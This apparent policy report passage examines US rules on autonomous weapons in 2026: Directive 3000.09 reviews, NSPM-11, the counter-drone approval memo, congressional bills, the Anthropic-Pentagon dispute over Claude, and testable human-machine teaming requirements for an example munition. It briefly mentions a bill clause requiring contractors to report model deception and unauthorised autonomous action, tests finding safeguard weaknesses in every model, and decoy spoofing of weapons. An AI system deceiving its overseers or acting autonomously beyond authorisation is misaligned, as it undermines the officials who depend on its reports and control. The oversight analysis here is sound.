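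The main questions that the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* lists for lawyers are whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause unnecessary injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule prohibits weapons of that class. The example munition would probably pass, because its users can direct it at military radars in places without civilians.

A weapon that passes the review can still be used in an unlawful strike. Senior officials can also reject it if they decide that it leaves its users too little judgment or fails too often.

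The directive also requires a legal review when a service plans to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. American policy is stricter here than the CCW's September report, because states dropped a similar rule from it.

### Waivers and secrecy

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts, and nobody has to publish one. A waiver removes only the senior reviews, so the separate requirements for testing, training and legal review still apply.

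Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the procedure is. According to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. At a briefing for campaigners in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps the reviews were secret, or perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one. The services may also have designed weapons that leave target selection to people in order to avoid the review.

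One of the standards reviewers must apply is the department's responsible-AI strategy, which the department has only partly carried out. In April 2026, 29 of the strategy's 64 actions were incomplete, according to UA.News' *GAO*, which relays a Defense News article on a Government Accountability Office report. The department's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February.

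The same auditors surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this doesn't prove that any weapon missed a required check. But an autonomous weapon shouldn't pass the review before fielding if its developers still don't know whether anyone will continuously monitor it.

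### The overdue update

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No updated version appears to be public as of early December.

The Pentagon may have issued a revised directive without publishing it, as it did with its new targeting doctrine. It has continued to reorganise its work on autonomy. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems is due to begin operating by October 2027. The article lists the Pentagon's deadlines for setting up the command but doesn't mention a revised directive. The 2023 directive is the latest public version, though outsiders can't be certain that it is still in force.

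NSPM-11 gives only general guidance on what the updated directive should contain. The directive must respect the chain of command and fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial AI for military use. The same policy requires testing and calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The memorandum doesn't mention the standard of appropriate human judgment, so it neither protects nor removes that standard. It uses the term "controllability", which means being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. An operator who watches the example munition on video and can abort its dive would have this kind of control without choosing any target. If the Pentagon replaced the judgment standard with controllability, it could put much less emphasis on what people decide before launch.

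The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons, but the wording would also allow a modest revision. Just Security recommends a modest revision that sets clearer limits on what counts as a specific target group and adds language for AI that plans attacks across several weapons. The public may never see the whole policy, since NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex.

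### The new targeting doctrine

In April 2026, before the president's order, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg gained access to it and described it in June. NDTV carries Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

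A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. The new edition also expands the material on reducing civilian harm.

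The Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, said the revision followed several years of work that drew on exercises, wargames and other sources.

The reply and the doctrine don't necessarily conflict, because the Pentagon was describing what its AI does now, while the chapter describes what forces may need later. But the directive allows weapons that select their own targets, so the reply is not a statement of the directive's rules. The reply can also be true only if it excludes automatic missile defences, either because the Pentagon doesn't count their software as AI or because it doesn't consider their individual shots critical decisions.

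The doctrine does not itself approve any weapon. Under the 2023 directive, a system in which AI starts an attack and a person only monitors it would still need senior review unless an exemption applied. The chapter is more useful as a sign of what the Pentagon expects to submit for approval.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon has already changed the approval process for weapons that shoot down, jam or otherwise stop drones. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed it up, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes in detail. UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems, or drones. The main changes are:

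- Lawyers should generally complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim or conditional approvals while staff finish the longer-term paperwork.
- Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If they don't respond within 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office.

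Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance in November, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). The corrected version requires officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The correction also removed a sentence saying that a deputy general counsel would help coordinate a review before fielding. The Pentagon did not immediately explain why.

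The memo does not change the rules on operational use or authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to reprint the Pentagon's announcement. The published summaries don't mention Directive 3000.09, but many counter-drone weapons are already exempt from senior review because they defend bases under an operator's supervision or only jam their targets. Legal and safety reviews are therefore among the main checks on these weapons, and the memo puts pressure on those reviews.

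The incentives also favour approval. An official who refuses a request must justify the decision to a task force whose job is to get counter-drone weapons into use. The summaries describe no similar duty to justify an approval. Written reasons are good practice for refusals and at least as important for doubtful approvals.

### Whether the reviews should be faster

The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) quotes Hegseth's argument that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The newspaper cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Unauthorised drones have also flown over American bases, and if one killed a soldier while officials were processing paperwork, that death would also count against the review. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone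 pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

The directive's rules strengthen this argument. A large enough change in enemy countermeasures or in the weapon's algorithms requires a new senior review, and in a drone war both can change within weeks. If three of the department's most senior officials had to approve each major adaptation twice, troops could be fighting with software the enemy had already learned to defeat. Officials can reduce the problem by defining the scope of an approval broadly, but then they are approving changes they haven't seen.

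Some reviews could be faster without becoming weaker. If the Army has tested a weapon's safety mechanism, the Air Force will learn little by testing it again. Ten days may be enough for a legal review if the lawyers already have good data on how often the weapon misidentifies its targets, but there is a risk that officials will press them to start without enough data.

Interim approval is harder to justify for the example munition than for a jammer that protects a base. If the jammer makes a mistake, staff can often switch it off and restore the signal. The munition's mistakes could kill people, and testers need time to find out what else in an area sends signals that match those in its library.

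A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, raised similar concerns about a rushed update. He sent Hegseth six sets of questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He wanted to know how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that result from the recommendations of decision-support software, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group that develops these weapons has its own staff for preventing and investigating civilian harm.

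His most original question is about deliberate deception. An adversary could trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping that the country would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. For the example munition, a decoy transmitter beside a clinic might be enough. The 2023 directive already requires tests against spoofing and other enemy countermeasures, so the update needs no new principle for this threat, but it would have to leave testers enough time to try such tricks themselves.

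Gallego asked Hegseth for these safeguards because the secretary can change the directive without a vote in Congress. A Senate bill would put the senior review into law.

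## Limits set by Congress and by AI suppliers

Congress and the companies that sell AI to the Pentagon can both limit how it uses autonomous weapons. A statute binds the Pentagon until Congress changes the law, while the conditions in a company's contract bind only the customer who signs it, and only while the contract lasts.

Congress and the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both tried to set limits on military AI in 2026. Congress does not appear to have finished its bill. Anthropic asked for two conditions, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the company's products off military systems.

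### The Senate committee's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), its draft of the annual defence policy act for fiscal 2027. The committee approved the draft 18 to 9 in June, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the rules largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, although Republicans control the committee.

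The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and doesn't want to ban it. But its rules would put the directive's senior review into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish the review by issuing a new directive. They would also give legal force to the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require weapons to let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

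Both phrases are vague, and an auditor would struggle to apply either one. The more specific requirements are easier to check.

| Requirement | What an auditor could check | What stays vague |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the weapon | Whether they can follow it during a mission | How closely they must watch, and how many weapons one person may supervise |
| Operators can intervene or end an attack | Whether a stop command exists, and how often it works in tests | How much time they need to use it |
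| Fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control | Whether the mechanisms work in tests | What manual control means once the radio link has failed |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | Which data arrive, and how late | What counts as adequate |
| The department keeps records of target selection data and logic | Whether the records exist for a given strike | How much they must explain |
| The Pentagon's test office makes sure weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy | Whether the tests took place, and under what conditions | How many failures are acceptable |
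| A repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Whether known incidents appear in it | What counts as a near miss |
| AI takes no part in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Whether a person must give the order | How far software may inform that person |

Record-keeping is probably the most useful of these requirements. If the example munition destroyed a civilian weather radar, investigators could use a record of the signal it received and the library entry it matched to find the error and correct it before the next flight. Because the munition blows itself up, it would have to transmit the record before impact. If the enemy were jamming the radio, the record of the final seconds would be lost.

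Jamming causes a bigger problem for the clause on manual control. An operator can't steer a munition over a jammed link, so a strict reading would rule out the example munition anywhere the enemy has a good jammer. A looser reading would accept a munition that ditches itself when it loses contact. Ditching would be safer for civilians, but it isn't manual control in the ordinary sense.

The bill also requires weapons to comply with international law, rules of engagement and the department's policy. The policy requirement adds little, since the department writes the policy.

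The committee's text categorically prohibits using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is the firmest limit in the bill, but the Arms Control Association notes that it doesn't stop the Pentagon from using AI to choose nuclear targets. It's also unclear whether the ban applies when a president orders a launch after reading an AI system's warning of an attack.

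### Who could enforce the law

Courts would probably play a small part. The Senate clauses impose duties on the Pentagon, and such clauses rarely give outsiders a right to sue. American judges are also reluctant to review military targeting. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The judges held that the decision to attack was a political question, which courts don't decide.

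Auditors would have a better chance. The Government Accountability Office could ask for the records of fifty strikes and tell Congress how many were missing, and Congress could then withhold money. The Senate bill already uses this kind of pressure elsewhere by restricting officials' travel until they meet certain objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). The Arms Control Association's summary mentions no such penalty in the rules on autonomy. Congress could add one by withholding the money to buy a weapon until the weapon's record-keeping worked.

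Much would also depend on the Pentagon's test office, which would have to check that weapons perform as expected. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### Stricter and looser alternatives

Several other members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced their own bills in June and July.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* comes closest to a ban. It would forbid the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons unless they fit a short list of exceptions. The list closely resembles the directive's exemptions from senior review, but the bill would ban all other autonomous weapons rather than let senior officials approve them. The example munition would therefore be illegal even over an empty desert. A supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat by destroying its attackers would apparently be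 illegal too, because the bill leaves out the directive's exemption for such weapons.

Gillibrand's bill would also regulate software that recommends targets. A senior official would have to approve it in writing before troops used it in operations, and the people accountable for its use would need the training, information and practical ability to override it. The officer who approves forty map symbols an hour doesn't have that information. The Pentagon might reply that the bill requires this information only "to the extent technically feasible".

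Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* is closer to the committee's rules, which incorporate substantial portions of it. Its requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". These qualifiers could remove much of the protection, because a manufacturer could design a munition without a video link and then argue that supervision isn't appropriate for that design. The Arms Control Association's short account of the committee's rules doesn't mention such qualifiers, but it may have left them out. Whether the final law includes them may matter more than which requirements it lists.

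Other parts of Kelly's bill are more precise than the committee's rules as the Arms Control Association describes them. The test office would have to certify some autonomous weapons before the Pentagon fielded them, retest them after any significant software update, and publish its testing standards. Troops would have to report any time a weapon selected a target its commander didn't intend, even if it never fired. So if the example munition chose a weather radar and the operator aborted its dive, the near miss would go into the repository.

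Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, if they use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets. It could therefore cover weapons that the directive exempts from senior review because an operator makes the final selection.

Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use these weapons to kill. This requirement is weak because oversight alone would satisfy it, so a commander wouldn't have to approve the attack. But for five years, commanders and operators would also have to verify each target using a second source, or data that didn't come exclusively from AI. Missile defences would be exempt.

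Verification would mean the first officer couldn't rely on the word "hostile" on her screen if it came only from AI. Checking another source each time would probably bring her well below forty approvals an hour. The effect on the example munition is less certain. AI doesn't generate its radar signals, but its operator doesn't know which vehicle the munition has selected until it starts to dive. The version that reports a match and waits for an answer would fit the rule much better.

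Beyer's bill would also make the Pentagon report how often the new procedures had delayed or prevented the use of force. This would be useful evidence for both sides, since neither has good figures on how long human checks take in combat.

### The state of the bills in December 2026

The House passed its version of the annual defence act on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The bill would set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House committee's version also included a framework for deploying AI models faster, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported in June. Neither article mentions an equivalent of the Senate's rules on human judgment. Incident reporting has the best chance of reaching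 the final act because both chambers want some form of it.

The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when a motion to begin debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats opposed the motion because of the war with Iran and the bill's overall cost, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on autonomous weapons. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to add safeguards to the act.

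As of early December, no final act appears to be public. In several recent years, negotiators have merged the House bill with the Senate committee's draft without waiting for a full Senate vote, so the rules could still pass quickly. If they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Existing law is less ambitious, although LawAI, a legal research group, lists a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons in the fiscal 2026 act.

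### The dispute over Claude

While Congress was still drafting these bills, Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by the congressional analysts Harris and Cho, reports that the Pentagon had been using Anthropic's models for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American companies had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

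In a January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. A supplier that accepted this wording could not forbid a use that the law allowed.

Anthropic said in February that it had requested exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance of Americans. It requested the first because it did "not believe that today's frontier AI models are reliable enough" for such weapons. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models, such as Claude. Anthropic considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

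Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and only wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the Pentagon should do with Claude than about whether a supplier could forbid particular uses. Accepting the limits would have had little immediate effect if the Pentagon had no such plans, but the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change course later.

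On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense up to six months to phase it out. The same day, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a label normally associated with suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on military systems. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

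The exceptions were narrow. The example munition doesn't need a frontier model, so Anthropic's terms wouldn't have affected it. They also wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Pentagon from using Claude to propose targets to the officer who approves forty an hour, because a person formally makes each decision. The exception would have mattered if a frontier model itself selected a weapon's targets, or perhaps if it directed a swarm of the munitions.

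Anthropic's claim about reliability was plausible, though the public evidence for it is indirect. Harris and Cho cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested whether people could get around models' safeguards and reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A model with weak safeguards isn't necessarily bad at recognising a tank, although an enemy might be able to exploit the same weaknesses. Because the claim was about the models of early 2026, a better contract term might have named the tests a model had to pass before the Pentagon could use it in a weapon, so that the restriction could end if the models improved.

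### Two lawsuits with different results

Anthropic sued the government twice on 9 March, because the Pentagon had designated it under two different statutes.

On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one of the designations and Trump's order. On 27 August the same judge permanently blocked that designation and Hegseth's order that other defence contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. According to Harris and Cho, the judge found that the Pentagon had violated the company's rights under the First and Fifth Amendments and had broken the law on how agencies make decisions.

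The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, so the Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's products from its own systems unless a court intervenes again. But the Pentagon can't enforce the order that would have made other contractors choose between Anthropic and the military.

Both cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier. As Harris and Cho describe them, the rulings didn't decide whether frontier models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons or how much human control such weapons need. The courts gave some protection to Anthropic's right to disagree with the Pentagon, but they didn't make its two exceptions binding on anyone.

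### What other suppliers accepted

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. Anthropic was not among them. Most of the terms aren't public, so it's hard to tell whether any of these companies obtained limits that Anthropic couldn't.

OpenAI published part of the agreement it reached with the Pentagon at the end of February. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, but barred the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause seems to forbid little that the directive allows. OpenAI said the contract fixed the relevant rules as they stood at signing. If so, the clause would at least prevent a later, looser directive from expanding what the Pentagon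 could do with OpenAI's models.

The sequence shows that limits set by suppliers are weak mainly because the Pentagon can buy from another company when one refuses a use. Each additional supplier makes a refusal less effective. Refusing is also easier for a rich company. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February, so it could afford to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. A small company that sold only to the military could hardly have taken the same risk.

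Even a limit written into a signed contract can be hard to enforce. If a model runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier may be able to monitor how people use it and block some requests. Once a copy is inside a munition or on a classified network that the supplier can't see, the supplier has to rely on the customer to report violations. The government can usually end the contract when it chooses, and civilians harmed by a prohibited use normally can't sue under the contract because they aren't parties to it.

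### Whether suppliers should set limits at all

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the country fights, rather than Anthropic's executives. Different suppliers would also set different rules. A headquarters using software from five companies might have to follow five sets of restrictions, and could discover during an operation that one of them forbade what it was about to do.

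A supplier that can switch off a system in use is a more serious threat. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* says companies have proposed to own a missile-defence system and license it to the Pentagon. Critics feared that the companies could then arbitrarily shut it off or restrict it. No government should accept that risk in missile defence if it has an alternative.

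But refusing to sell is different from switching off a weapon during a battle. A company that states its conditions before signing leaves the government free to reject them, as the Pentagon did. An ammunition maker that warns its shells are unsafe above a certain temperature isn't taking over defence policy, and Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons was partly a similar safety warning. Its exception for surveillance was more openly political, so the Pentagon's argument applies better there, although companies can also refuse business on moral grounds.

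The democratic argument is also incomplete while Congress hasn't legislated. A contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves the limits to the law. The law of armed conflict forbids many attacks, but American statutes contain few specific limits on autonomous weapons. Most of the detailed rules are in the Pentagon's own directive, so in practice such a contract leaves many decisions to the Pentagon. If Congress passed the Senate committee's rules, they would automatically apply to every contract for lawful use. Elected politicians would then have set the limits, and suppliers would have less reason to write their own.

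Suppliers would still know things that legislators and officers don't, such as how a model failed in the company's own tests. If a company could lose its defence business by admitting a weakness, other companies would have an incentive to keep quiet about theirs.

Section 1634 of the Senate bill, which is separate from the bill's rules on human judgment, would partly remedy this. It would require large AI contractors to report "materially concerning model behavior", including deception and unauthorised autonomous action, if the behavior could affect national security or the department's work. They would have 72 hours to report an acute risk. Officials would learn what the supplier knows, but the supplier would not gain a veto.

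But the clause covers a contractor only if it has AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either has spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or uses a model from a company that has. It probably would not cover the maker of the example munition, because the weapon needs no such model. The Pentagon would need to use the munition's own contract to require the maker to disclose which civilian radars the library can mistake for military ones.

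## Writing requirements for a human-machine team

A contract for the munition could also specify what its operators must be able to see, understand and change. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague for this, so the contract needs requirements that a weapon can pass or fail.

### Which standards exist, and whom they bind

No country appears to have a binding standard for human-machine teaming. Armed forces do have binding rules on designing equipment for its users, and researchers have written several non-binding guides to teaming.

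The binding rules fall under human-systems integration, which means planning a machine together with the staff, training and procedures it will need. American programmes must start this planning early. The US Department of War (the Defense Department's name for itself since 2025) says the goal is to optimise "total system performance and total ownership costs". A cheap and accurate weapon might technically meet that goal even if its operator can't follow what it is doing.

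For details, designers use MIL-STD-1472, a standard for such things as displays, controls and alarms. In July 2026, EverySpec, a website that collects military standards, still listed revision H, from September 2020, as the newest version. In these standards, "shall" marks a binding provision and "should" an optional one, but even a "shall" binds a manufacturer only if the contract cites the standard. MIL-STD-1472 can help ensure that an operator finds the abort button and can read its label, but it is less help in ensuring that the operator knows when to press it. Britain's Defence Standard 00-251 covers seven areas, including staffing, training and system safety, according to *Human Systems Integration*, an article in the online engineering reference SEBoK.

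The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed guide to teaming. It comes from MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, and collects more than a hundred general requirements from published research. Walker, Dominguez and colleagues explain that the guide takes this form because the people who buy military systems work with requirements and weren't systematically using research on automation. The guide is not official policy, although most of its sentences contain "shall". MITRE based it on a literature search from 2016 and 2017, so it predates the large language models that armed forces now use for planning.

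The UK Ministry of Defence's concept note *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) offers ideas for planning future forces but sets no rules. It calls the development of "appropriate standards and robust assurance and certification regimes" critical. The ministry still listed the note as guidance in May 2026. *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024) addresses how human-machine teams make decisions, but it is an unedited information note for a later concept.

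*A Framework for Human Decision-Making* has a similar status. IEEE is an engineering association that writes standards, but it published this 63-page document as a white paper in October 2024. The paper covers decisions across the life of a defence system and is meant to help people identify the technical conditions for obeying the law. NATO's research organisation has also published reports on teaming, which members do not have to follow.

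More recent policy doesn't seem to have filled the gap. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no teaming standard among the major updates between November 2024 and April 2026. The nearest entry is a February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems. Directive 3000.09 comes closer to a binding rule, since it requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but doesn't specify how to measure that. JSP 936 binds British defence staff but covers AI in general.

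A buyer can still copy sentences from any of these guides into a contract as requirements, which the manufacturer would then have to meet. But buyers have to do this again for each programme, and a buyer in a hurry can leave the requirements out.

### From a quality to a testable sentence

McDermott and colleagues sort their requirements into ten themes. Observability means people can see what the machine is doing and why. Predictability means they can tell what it will do next, and directability means they can redirect it. Trust is calibrated when people rely on the machine as much as its reliability in that situation justifies. Common ground means a shared understanding of the task. The other themes include alerts, alternative plans and the layout of information.

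These requirements need adapting, and some contradict each other because no single system is meant to meet them all. McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five people in each role, for about 90 minutes each, and then rewriting the general requirements to fit the tasks those people describe. One general requirement is that an operator can redirect the automation's tasks. For an automated telescope, this became two requirements, that the operator can change the scan pattern and that the operator can intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome.

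Interviews can't cover everyone a weapon affects. A human-factors case study of a drone with an autonomous weapon, published by the European Defence Agency, counts civilians around the target among the people designers have to consider. A checklist can help designers account for people they can't interview. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-Making* (2021), from the American research institute CNA, collected 565 "risk elements" from documents by both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons and grouped them into 13 categories to consider before handing a decision to a machine.

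Nobody can test the example munition against the general requirement that automation shall direct attention "with enough time to allow the operator to intervene effectively", because "enough" and "effectively" are too vague. The writer has to decide which event triggers the alert, how many seconds the operator needs, how often the weapon must provide them and under what conditions. The result might be: "When a munition declares a target, a trained operator shall have at least 20 seconds to review it before an abort would come too late, in 95% of declarations, under the jamming expected on the mission." Both numbers are invented, and a real programme would need trials to set them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends field observation and interviews to establish how people will actually use a system.

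Another way to find requirements is to go through a mission and ask how the people and machines depend on each other. Drake et al. (2022), a student team, did this for a strike mission involving a crewed aircraft, a drone launched from it and a ground station. They analysed what the people and machines would need to observe, predict and direct in each other, and used the results to derive system requirements. In the munition's case, the software matches the signal and the operator is supposed to catch its mistakes. The operator can't do that without seeing the match, so the screen has to show it.

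One of McDermott and colleagues' requirements would be dangerous in a weapon. Under it, automation must not stop operators from exceeding the system's normal limits when they think it necessary. This makes sense for a pilot who needs maximum power to avoid a mountain. But an operator who could enlarge the munition's search box in mid-flight could undo the judgment that made the launch lawful. A better rule for weapons is that operators can always tighten the limits, but only the commander can loosen them, after assessing the wider area or longer flight.

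### Ten requirements for the example munition

The table turns the main qualities into requirements for the version of the munition that reports its matches. All the numbers are invented.

| Quality | Requirement | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | The operator can see which signal the munition has matched, how closely, and how long remains | Operators answer questions about all three within 5 seconds, in 95% of trials | An attack begins and the operator has to search for the reason |
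| Predictability | Trained operators can foresee what the munition will do | They predict its behaviour correctly in at least 90% of simulated situations | Their predictions get worse after a software update |
| Directability | The operator can abort, shrink the box, remove a radar type or keep the munition circling | Time from command to response, and share of commands that work under jamming | The screen confirms a command that never reached the munition |
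| Calibrated trust | Operators rely on matches according to their accuracy | Approval rates for real targets and for false matches | Operators approve both at similar rates |
| Shared understanding | The operator and the software work from the same plan and limits | Testers pause a simulation and compare the operator's account with the settings | The operator still has the old search box in mind |
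| Workload | The operator has time to review each declared target | No more than 5% of declarations go unreviewed | Time runs out on one target while the operator is checking another |
| Handover | One named person is always responsible for the abort command | Seconds with nobody responsible; share of incoming operators who can state the limits and pending matches | Each operator thinks the other is watching |
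| Lost link | After 5 seconds without contact, the munition does what the commander chose before launch | Share of jamming trials in which it does so | The software treats lost contact as approval |
| Training | Operators know the library's recorded weaknesses and have practised with decoys and jamming | Pass rate on unfamiliar scenarios, repeated after each significant update | Operators handle routine matches but miss a weather radar |
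| Logging | Investigators can reconstruct every attack | Share of test attacks with a complete, timed record of signals, matches, limits and commands | The record stops before the dive |

McDermott and colleagues found some of these problems in a prototype. In July 2017 they helped evaluate Advanced IMPACT, which lets an operator command several uncrewed vehicles by choosing ready-made plans called plays. The software sometimes started a play by itself, and users had to investigate why. Vehicles with failed sensors carried on until an operator noticed and corrected them.

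Trust is probably the hardest quality to specify, because a manufacturer may want as much of it as possible. McDermott and colleagues advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, so the test needs plenty of false matches. If every signal in the test came from a real military radar, an operator who approved everything without looking would get a perfect score.

The UK Ministry of Defence also warns against filtering information until only one choice looks rational, because this creates "the illusion of a human made decision". The officer who approves forty map symbols an hour sees information filtered this way. A requirement could prevent this by making the software also display the evidence against a target. For example, the munition's screen could show the next most likely match in the library, such as a weather radar, and the distance to the nearest protected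 site.

The ministry wants operators to be able to take over machines from a shared pool, so that whoever understands the situation best can use them. It suggests limits on what each person may do. For example, someone in an operations room might be permitted to aim an aircraft's camera briefly, but not to fly the aircraft. For the munition, several people could have an abort command, as long as one of them remains responsible for watching.

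Some of these requirements will conflict. The more evidence the screen shows, the longer each review takes, so improving observability can increase the workload. Testing each requirement separately would miss this, so the contract should require the munition to meet them all in the same trial. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, wrote that such teams had never gone through formal military testing, so the first programmes to test them will have few examples to follow.

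### Limits set before launch

Most of the table depends on a working radio link. Ioana Puscas, a researcher at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three kinds of control over autonomous weapons: setting the weapon's parameters, controlling the environment where people use it, and interacting with it during use. Commanders can set the parameters and choose the environment before launch, so jamming disrupts these two kinds of control less than it disrupts an abort command. For the munition, that means limits on target type, area, duration and number of attacks.

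The signal library limits the type of target. Before a flight, the officer can delete any radar that the software tends to confuse with a civilian one, but the munition will then miss some real targets. Testers can check the limit by transmitting signals that aren't on the list and counting how often the munition attacks. The limit doesn't protect against decoys that imitate a listed radar.

The limit on area is only as reliable as the munition's navigation. If its position estimate could be wrong by 500 metres, the software has to treat the 20 km box as 500 metres smaller on every side, which leaves 361 of the 400 square kilometres. If jamming makes the error larger than this margin, the munition should break off. The limit also has to apply to the target's position, or a munition just inside the box could attack a vehicle outside it.

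Duration should depend on how long the officer's information stays valid, not on how long the munition can fly. Suppose the officer checks the roads at 9:00 and expects the result to hold for an hour. A munition launched at 9:20 should stop searching at 10:00, even though it could fly for two hours. If the launch is delayed by half an hour, the munition has only ten minutes to search.

Limiting the number of attacks is easy for one munition, which has one warhead, but harder for a group. Thirty munitions with permission for ten attacks could keep a shared count by radio. If jamming splits them into two groups after four attacks, each group could carry out the remaining six, bringing the total to sixteen. The simplest safeguard is to launch no more munitions than the number of attacks allowed. Or the commander could authorise ten particular munitions to attack and use the rest only to search.

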